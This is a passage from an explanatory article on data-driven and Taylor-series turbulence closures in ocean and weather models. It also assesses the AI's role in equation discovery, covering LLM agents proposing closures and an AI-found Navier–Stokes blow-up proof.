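Even with this friction, the original formula filled the flow with noise near the grid scale. Offline, it had correctly moved energy from small eddies back to large ones, but online it removed energy from the large eddies and generated it near the grid scale.

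To correct this, Perezhogin and his co-authors smoothed the stress before applying it to the flow. Their filter replaces each value by an average over a block of three by three cells, with the weights

[[1, 2, 1], [2, 4, 2], [1, 2, 1]] / 16

They applied the smoothing four times. For stress patterns that vary in one direction, this eliminates waves two cells long and keeps 6 per cent of a wave four cells long and 53 per cent of one eight cells long. Smoothing also breaks the cancellation that makes NGM2's energy transfer zero. To leading order, it adds products of second derivatives, like those in NGM4, and products of first and third derivatives. A second version also removes the large-scale part of the velocity gradients before calculating the stress, to imitate how small eddies interact with one another.

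The smoothed formula gave the most accurate average sea surface height at 1/4°, but hardly changed the kinetic energy. The version with both filters raised the kinetic energy about as much as two existing backscatter closures, but improved sea surface height less. Both versions worked on grids from 1/4° to 1/8° without retuning, but did poorly on coarser ones.

The second test used NeverWorld2, an idealised ocean that spans the equator and has 15 layers, a mid-ocean ridge and an open channel like the Drake Passage south of South America. Here smoothing was not enough. Currents became too fast, and boundaries between layers sank below the sea floor. About 40 per cent of the model area contained layers only about a centimetre thick. The researchers changed the numerical scheme and multiplied the stress by

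1 / (1 + √(ω² + D² + E²)/|f|)

where ω is the vorticity, D and E measure shearing and stretching, and f measures the strength of the Coriolis force. The factor halves the stress where the combined velocity gradients equal |f| and weakens it further where they are stronger.

With these changes, both filtered versions roughly tripled the kinetic energy at 1/4°. The table compares their errors, measured against a 1/32° simulation, with those of an existing closure that returns energy through a negative viscosity.

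| Simulation at 1/4° | Error in the depth of layer boundaries, Drake Passage | Error in average sea surface height |
|---|---|---|
| Biharmonic friction only | 52.1 m | 10.1 cm |
| Smoothed formula | 34.5 m | 9.0 cm |
| Formula with both filters | 26.9 m | 8.0 cm |
| Negative-viscosity closure | 27.8 m | 7.1 cm |

The formula with both filters matched an established closure but did not clearly beat it. The filtered formula took 6 per cent of the model's running time, compared with 2.5 per cent for the unfiltered one. A convolutional network that had worked in the two-layer basin generalised poorly to NeverWorld2.

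The Taylor series did not remove the need for tuning. For a filter twice as wide as the grid spacing h, NGM2 gives Zanna and Bolton's coefficient a size of h²/6. Perezhogin and his co-authors used h² to 2.5h² for the filtered versions, 6 to 15 times as large. Part of the increase makes up for the smoothing, which weakens the stress.

NeverWorld2 also suggests how NGM4's resolution requirement would apply to such a grid. The 1/32° simulation had about four times the kinetic energy of the unmodified 1/4° model. After smoothing to 1°, which the researchers treated as a plausible effective resolution for the coarse model, it still had about three times the coarse model's energy, or roughly three quarters of its own original energy. Smoothing must have kept less of the enstrophy, because small eddies hold a larger share of enstrophy than of energy. A model with that effective resolution would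 therefore miss the 80 per cent mark even if the 1/32° simulation resolved every eddy.

Zanna and Perezhogin report in *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* that related versions of the formula have since run in global ocean models. They also examine a closure that depends on how the strain on a parcel of water changes as it moves. This memory term could add kinetic energy to the resolved flow if its coefficient has the right sign. Nobody has yet tried it in a full ocean circulation model.

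Khani and Dawson (2023) derived an ocean closure from a Taylor series, independently of equation discovery, in *A Gradient Based Subgrid-Scale Parameterization for Ocean Mesoscale Eddies*. The closure covers both momentum and the transport of water within each density layer, and a dynamic procedure sets its constants from the flow. In offline tests on high-resolution ocean data, it predicted this transport well for grids of 1/4° and coarser, and captured the standing meanders that currents form over an uneven sea floor. The study did not run the closure online, so it needed no stabilisation and does not show whether the closure would be stable.

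### Nonlinear closures in a weather model

The Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), which scientists use for both regional weather and fine-scale wind, has included closures with products of velocity gradients since about 2010. Kharazmi, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Site-scale, Multi-resolution WRF Wind Modeling with Observational Nudging for Methane Emission Monitoring*, give the equation for one of two versions of its "nonlinear backscatter and anisotropy" closure:

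τᵢⱼ = −(CₛΔ)²[2√(2S\*ₘₙS\*ₘₙ) S\*ᵢⱼ + C₁(S\*ᵢₖS\*ₖⱼ − ⅓S\*ₘₙS\*ₘₙδᵢⱼ) + C₂(S\*ᵢₖR\*ₖⱼ − R\*ᵢₖS\*ₖⱼ)]

S\* is the velocity-gradient matrix plus its transpose, R\* is the matrix minus its transpose, and δᵢⱼ is 1 when i equals j and 0 otherwise. The first term is a Smagorinsky-type friction, which supplies the damping. The other two terms allow backscatter and let the stress point in a different direction from the strain. These terms contain only first derivatives, as NGM2 does, but their constants, C₁ and C₂, do not come from a filter's shape. The other version calculates the friction's strength from a separate equation for the energy of the small eddies.

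Mirocha and colleagues (2010), in *Implementation of a nonlinear subfilter turbulence stress model for large-eddy simulation*, tested both versions on wind over flat ground and over a low ridge. WRF's standard eddy-viscosity closures overpredicted the stress near the ground, and the nonlinear ones reduced this error. Coarse simulations with the nonlinear closures also agreed better with finer ones, including about where the wind separated and reversed near the ridge.

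The choice of closure made less difference in a harder, less controlled setting. Kharazmi and colleagues simulated the wind at an oil and gas site in Texas, with a grid spacing of 40 m in the innermost region. They compared the standard closure with both nonlinear ones while nudging the simulated wind towards readings from two sensors. Nudging changed the wind speeds at the sensors more than the closure did. This is a weak test of the closures, because all three runs were nudged towards readings from the same two sensors used to compare them. The nonlinear closures change only the momentum stress, and WRF still uses ordinary eddy diffusion for heat and moisture.

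Another closure for WRF limits the stress in the gradient model. Khani and Porte-Agel (2016), in *A new subgrid-scale turbulence parametrization*, take the pattern of the stress from the velocity gradients and its overall strength from the kinetic energy of the small eddies, so large gradients alone cannot produce an arbitrarily large stress. They then evaluated this closure in *A Modulated-Gradient Parametrization for the Large-Eddy Simulation of the Atmospheric Boundary Layer* (2017) for air near the ground without heating or cooling. Their later closure, in *A Gradient Tensor-Based Subgrid-Scale Parameterization* (2022), returns to an eddy viscosity but calculates it from the full velocity gradients instead of the strain. On coarse grids, it reproduced how layers of different density roll up into vortices and break into turbulence.

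### Better constants for simpler closures

Guan and Hassanzadeh have also pursued a route that accepts a poor match to the stress and aims for the right overall transfers. One of the closures they studied, by Malte Jansen and Isaac Held, combines friction with backscatter. In two dimensions, it changes the resolved vorticity at the rate

Π = −νₑ∇⁴ω̄ − ν_b∇²ω̄

where νₑ and ν_b are positive and vary only in time. The first term damps a wave of wavenumber k at a rate νₑk⁴, and the second amplifies it at a rate ν_bk². Large eddies therefore grow and small ones decay, with the boundary at k = √(ν_b/νₑ). Guan and Hassanzadeh set ν_b so that the second term returns 95 per cent of the energy the first removes. The closure can then drain enstrophy at small scales with little net loss of energy, as a two-dimensional flow requires.

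In *Online learning of eddy-viscosity and backscattering closures for geophysical turbulence* (2024), Guan, Hassanzadeh and their co-authors tuned the constants with ensemble Kalman inversion. This method runs simulations with different constants and compares their statistics with those of the DNS. It then uses how the statistics vary with the constants to choose better constants, and repeats the process. The method needs no exact map of the subgrid stress. The tuned constants were nearly the same across eight two-dimensional flows.

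Guan and Hassanzadeh's theory explains why. In it, the constants depend on A, the amplitude of the energy spectrum in the enstrophy cascade, and A was close to 2 in most of the flows. For the Jansen–Held closure, with Δ equal to the grid spacing, the constant is about (2/A)^(1/4)/π before a small correction for the returned energy. If A is 2, the constant is 0.32 before that correction. A single DNS snapshot can be enough to estimate A. The theory fits less well where the change in the Coriolis force with latitude organises the flow into jets. The spectrum there falls more steeply, roughly as k⁻⁴ instead of k⁻³, and the researchers call their adjustment for this case a first approximation.

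*Online Learning of a Spectral Eddy Viscosity Closure for Large Eddy Simulation* (2026) extends the tuning method to another closure, in which the eddy viscosity varies with eddy size. Guan and Hassanzadeh leave testing their theoretical constants in more realistic models to future work, but related backscatter closures already run in MOM6.

Returning energy can increase forecast errors. In one coarse ocean model, *New Wine in an Old Bottle* (2026) found larger errors in all five measured variables after 100 days with a backscatter closure than with ordinary Smagorinsky friction. Such a comparison can penalise a more energetic flow. If a forecast contains eddies of the right strength in unrelated places, its mean squared error is twice that of a forecast with no eddies. The more energetic model may still simulate the climate better, which a 100-day forecast score does not measure.

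## What the AI contributed

The "AI" in the Chicago work is the relevance vector machine, a regression method that Michael Tipping described in full in 2001. It is not a neural network, and the calculation is small by the standards of current AI. With 930 terms and 100 snapshots of a grid with 128 points on a side, the largest step takes about 1.4 trillion multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a minute.

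### Who did what

| Step | Researchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Data | chose the four flows, the filter and the grids, and ran the DNS | – |
| Candidate terms | wrote the rule that generates all 930 | – |
| Fit | chose squared error in the stress as the measure | calculated the weights and discarded uncertain terms |
| Length of the formula | required it to reproduce the energy transfer too, and picked the elbow of the curve | returned longer formulas as the threshold rose |
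| Interpretation | recognised the Taylor series and derived its general form | – |
| Online tests | built the closure into an LES and compared it with filtered DNS | – |

The list of candidate terms already contained some physics. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh designed it with the symmetries of the subgrid stress in mind, and it covers the combinations of strain and rotation that turbulence modellers have long used. The algorithm could not add a term that was not on the list.

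To account for the flow of energy, the researchers changed only how they chose among the formulas that the regression returned. The University of Chicago describes the division of work more loosely, saying that the team asked the AI to create its own equations, found the answer close but imperfect, and then asked the AI to take the flow of energy into account.

### Acceleration, and what was already in print

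Hassanzadeh told the university that AI "is not doing all of the discovering, but it is accelerating it". He added that "just throwing data at an algorithm may not be enough", because researchers also need to understand the underlying physics.

The claim that the search sped up the work is hard to test because nobody knows how long the work would have taken without it. The authors concede that the closure "could have been derived analytically decades ago". By 2006, the series and the finding that NGM2 transfers no energy in two dimensions had both been published, and Eyink had worked on both.

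Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh attribute the delay partly to modellers having mostly dropped gradient closures in favour of stable eddy viscosities. They also write that they saw the connection with the higher-order terms only after the search. The group had known since 2023 that NGM2 was the start of a Taylor series, so trying the next term by hand would have been a small step, but NGM2's failures gave them little reason to try it. Hassanzadeh credits the search with giving the team "confidence that pages and pages of calculations are worth trying", which is a more modest claim than discovery and fits the history better.

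### What the search added to the algebra

A Taylor series ranks its terms by powers of the filter width, and the ranking is reliable when the filter is narrow compared with the eddies. At the widths modellers use, a term from outside the series might fit the stress better. The algebra cannot rule this out, but searching simulation data can provide evidence.

Each stress component in NGM4 contains five products, and there are about 5.7 trillion ways to choose five terms from 930. The algorithm found the Taylor terms in all four flows without trying every combination, and it never kept an eddy viscosity or a memory term. A hand derivation would have given the same formula without showing that these well-known alternatives were unnecessary for the fit.

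The authors also conclude that eddy viscosity and memory "are not needed". The evidence supports this only for the terms in their library and the grids they used. The library did not contain Smagorinsky's formula, and its memory terms covered only the present rate of change of the vorticity and strain. Georgia Tech's NGMR, whose evolving field is also a form of memory, improved on NGM4.

The search also could not show whether a simulation would be stable, so the evidence on stability came from the LES runs. The search selects terms that resemble the exact stress, and would probably discard a damping term that keeps a simulation from breaking down but contributes little to the stress.

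### Whether the energy criterion was necessary

The Georgia Tech group found the fourth-order term without using energy transfer, so the Chicago criterion was not essential. This weakens Hassanzadeh's broader point less, because the group still used physics of a different kind when it allowed only candidate terms that rotate in the same way as the stress. It also had to decide that a small remainder was worth fitting. Fitting the remainder with the Chicago library, which does not enforce the symmetry, would separate these two influences. If the fourth-order term still appeared, the data would be enough to find it, though a researcher would still need physics to see why such a small correction matters.

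### Other ways to combine physics and learning

Three other groups published turbulence-related methods in 2026 that divide the work differently. Jianou Jiang and Budimir Rosic at Oxford also looked for a short formula. They studied turbulence near a smooth wall, where eddies gain energy from the main flow (production) and lose it as heat (dissipation). In detailed simulations, the ratio of production to dissipation is below 1 close to the wall, climbs to about 1.8 and then falls back towards 1. A common simplification treats the two as equal, which would overestimate dissipation by 80 per cent at the peak.

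Jiang and Rosic combined symbolic regression, which searches for mathematical expressions that fit data, with an analysis of the physics. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers use machine learning to simplify a longstanding turbulence problem*, a news story from September 2026, describes the resulting four-constant formula for the ratio. The researchers fitted the constants to simulations of channel flow, then compared the formula with 19 other profiles from channels, pipes and boundary layers without refitting it. It matched them closely near the wall. The formula reduced the error in estimated dissipation by 88 to 95 per cent compared with the simplification. The researchers have not yet established whether it makes full engineering simulations faster or more accurate.

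A team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory, including Xander de Wit and Daniel Livescu, gave neural networks a larger role when it modelled the paths of particles carried by turbulence. The networks learn from data within the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, the theoretical framework that had also prompted the Chicago group to include memory terms. The team trained the model only on short-term predictions, but it also reproduced the long-term statistics accurately, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Data-driven modeling captures particle motion in turbulence* (2026).

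Memory was central to this model but absent from the Chicago formula. One plausible reason is that a particle's current position and velocity reveal very little about the surrounding flow, so its past motion adds useful information, whereas a large-eddy simulation (LES) already represents all the resolved eddies.

*New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* (Chandler, 2026) describes how Sunbochen Tang, Navid Azizan and Themistoklis Sapsis at MIT impose energy dissipation on a model as a hard physical constraint. The model learns the boundary of a region, and its energy must fall whenever a prediction lies outside. A prediction that leaves the region therefore returns, and its values cannot grow without limit. The researchers illustrate this with the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that are a standard example of chaos.

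Such a guarantee addresses the kind of failure that affected NGM2 and some neural-network closures, and NGM4 has no comparable guarantee. However, a model can stay within realistic limits and still predict the wrong flow.

### Closures proposed by AI agents

In all of this work, people set up the search. Other researchers in 2026 handed more of the process to AI agents, which are large language models that can write code, run it and use the results to decide what to try next.

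*Gradient-Aware AI Agents for Autonomous Turbulence Model Discovery via Differentiable CFD* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two-dimensional turbulence. The agents had to find a closure that would let a large-eddy simulation with 64 grid points on a side reproduce the energy spectrum of a simulation with 512. They proposed a formula or a neural network, wrote the code and ran the simulation. They could also calculate how the error would change with each constant and adjust the constants accordingly. Each run allowed up to 30 experiments and took 4 to 11 hours without human help.

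The best result came from Smagorinsky's 1963 formula with a constant of 0.154, which cut the error score from 9.5 to 0.66. A modified Leith closure from another run scored 0.71, but the difference between the two scores is smaller than the random variation between simulations. The best neural network scored 1.96. Liu and colleagues observed that the proposals mostly started from classic closures and included no recent or specialised ones.

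The set-up required the closure to be an eddy viscosity, which had already excluded NGM4. It also scored closures only on the energy spectrum, which an eddy viscosity can reproduce even when it gets the stress wrong. The Smagorinsky and Leith versions had indistinguishable scores, but the Leith version did better on the distribution of vorticity gradients, which was not part of the score.

Another test showed that a formula can score better while matching the true law less closely. The researchers ran a reference simulation with a known damping law and gave the agents only its energy spectrum. One run recovered the form of the law and came within about 10 per cent of both constants, for a score of 0.76. In its last experiment, it added a Smagorinsky term that the true law does not contain. The score improved to 0.34, but one of the constants moved away from its true value. All of these runs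 used GPT-5-mini, a small language model, and Liu and colleagues expect that stronger models may propose better closures.

In *Automated Discovery of Physically Interpretable Subgrid Length Scales for Detached Eddy Simulation*, Chen, Yang and He (2026) gave their agents a more specific idea. Detached eddy simulation uses an averaged model near walls and LES farther away, and it needs a length that represents the local grid size. The standard choice is the longest side of a grid cell. They instead asked for the cell's width at right angles to the local vortex axis. They supplied the formula and left open only how to find the axis.

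Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proposed several definitions, checked them against rules the researchers had written, and coded them. Each run took about 25 minutes, not counting the flow simulations. The best candidate outperformed the standard length in all four test flows, including air moving past an iced wing section. Its accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of a length designed by experts.

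In *PhysMiner* (2026), agents also modified an existing closure. For flow over a series of hills, they proposed Smagorinsky's formula with an extra factor to suppress the viscosity in response to rotation. Liu and colleagues note that people still had to implement and test this closure separately.

In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, Lamb (2026) compared agents with and without expert guidance, although they modeled rain instead of turbulence. Climate models use formulas for the rates at which cloud droplets collide and merge into raindrops. Ten language models each produced ten sets of these formulas unattended, revising them after automatic feedback from simulations. On 100 simulations reserved for testing, 19 of the 100 sets predicted the mass of rain more accurately than the best published physical scheme. Only two still beat it after Lamb refitted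 that scheme's constants to the same data.

Both successful candidates came from Claude Opus 5.5, and the better one kept part of the published scheme's structure. In a separate experiment, an expert spent about 22 hours and 131 prompts guiding Claude Opus 4.8 towards a new neural-network closure, which was less accurate than several existing schemes. More guidance did not ensure a better result, but the experiments used different language models, so they do not isolate the effect of guidance. Lamb considers it unclear whether agents can find better physical descriptions or mainly recombine existing ideas.

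In these studies people still chose the process to model, and in the controlled tests they also supplied the reference data and the measure of success. Agents did much of the work in between. The Chicago group's most important contribution was to recognise that its own measure left out energy transfer. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would notice such an omission. A direct test would give the failed NGM2 simulations, with no mention of energy, to an agent whose language model was trained only on data from before the Chicago result.

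### The Navier–Stokes proof

AI agents have already produced original results about fluid equations where a computer can check the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and carries a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents found the proof using an unreleased OpenAI model. The work took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

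In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force stirs it. The force is designed so that the velocity at one place becomes infinite while the total kinetic energy stays finite. Schneider (2026) points out in *Headlines and inside stories* that the question remains open when there is no outside force.

A closure has to work for the turbulence that actually occurs, whereas the mathematicians needed only one flow that breaks down and could design the force to produce it. Real fluids never reach infinite speed, because the incompressible equations stop applying once energy concentrates at very small scales. In ordinary turbulence, viscosity removes the energy at a small but finite scale. Schneider therefore concludes that researchers can learn little from the proof about how to model or predict turbulence.

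Mathematicians proved decades ago that smooth two-dimensional flows, like those in the Chicago study, stay smooth, because a flat flow cannot stretch its vortices. Simulations with NGM2 did "blow up", but the closure caused this, not the Navier–Stokes equations. A proof could not identify a single correct closure, because the same resolved flow can have different subgrid stresses. Modellers have to choose a closure by weighing its accuracy, its stability and the computation it needs, and Lean cannot check that choice.

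### Understanding and trust

Some mathematicians welcomed the proof, while others worried that such systems could weaken human understanding. Tapio Schneider, the climate scientist who had handled the Chicago group's earlier paper as a journal editor, extended this debate to science and engineering in his September 2026 essay. He argues that understanding is valuable in itself and also useful when people must act on a prediction before they can check it.

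Forecasters can compare an AI model's output with the weather every day, so they can trust the model without knowing how it works. Similarly, biologists can check the protein structures that the AI system AlphaFold predicts against experiments. But engineers build storm drains now for rainfall that may test them only decades later, and designers must commit to an aircraft's shape before it flies. In such cases, Schneider argues, trust depends on a chain of reasoning from the inputs to the prediction, in which people can test each step separately and know its limits.

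A closure formula with a derivation has an advantage over an unexplained fit because the derivation can show some of the formula's limits before any simulation. The derivation of NGM4 shows that the formula needs a Gaussian filter and becomes less accurate for eddies near the grid scale. The derivation does not explain the 80 per cent limit on enstrophy, so a modeller would have to check that limit again before using NGM4 in a different kind of flow.
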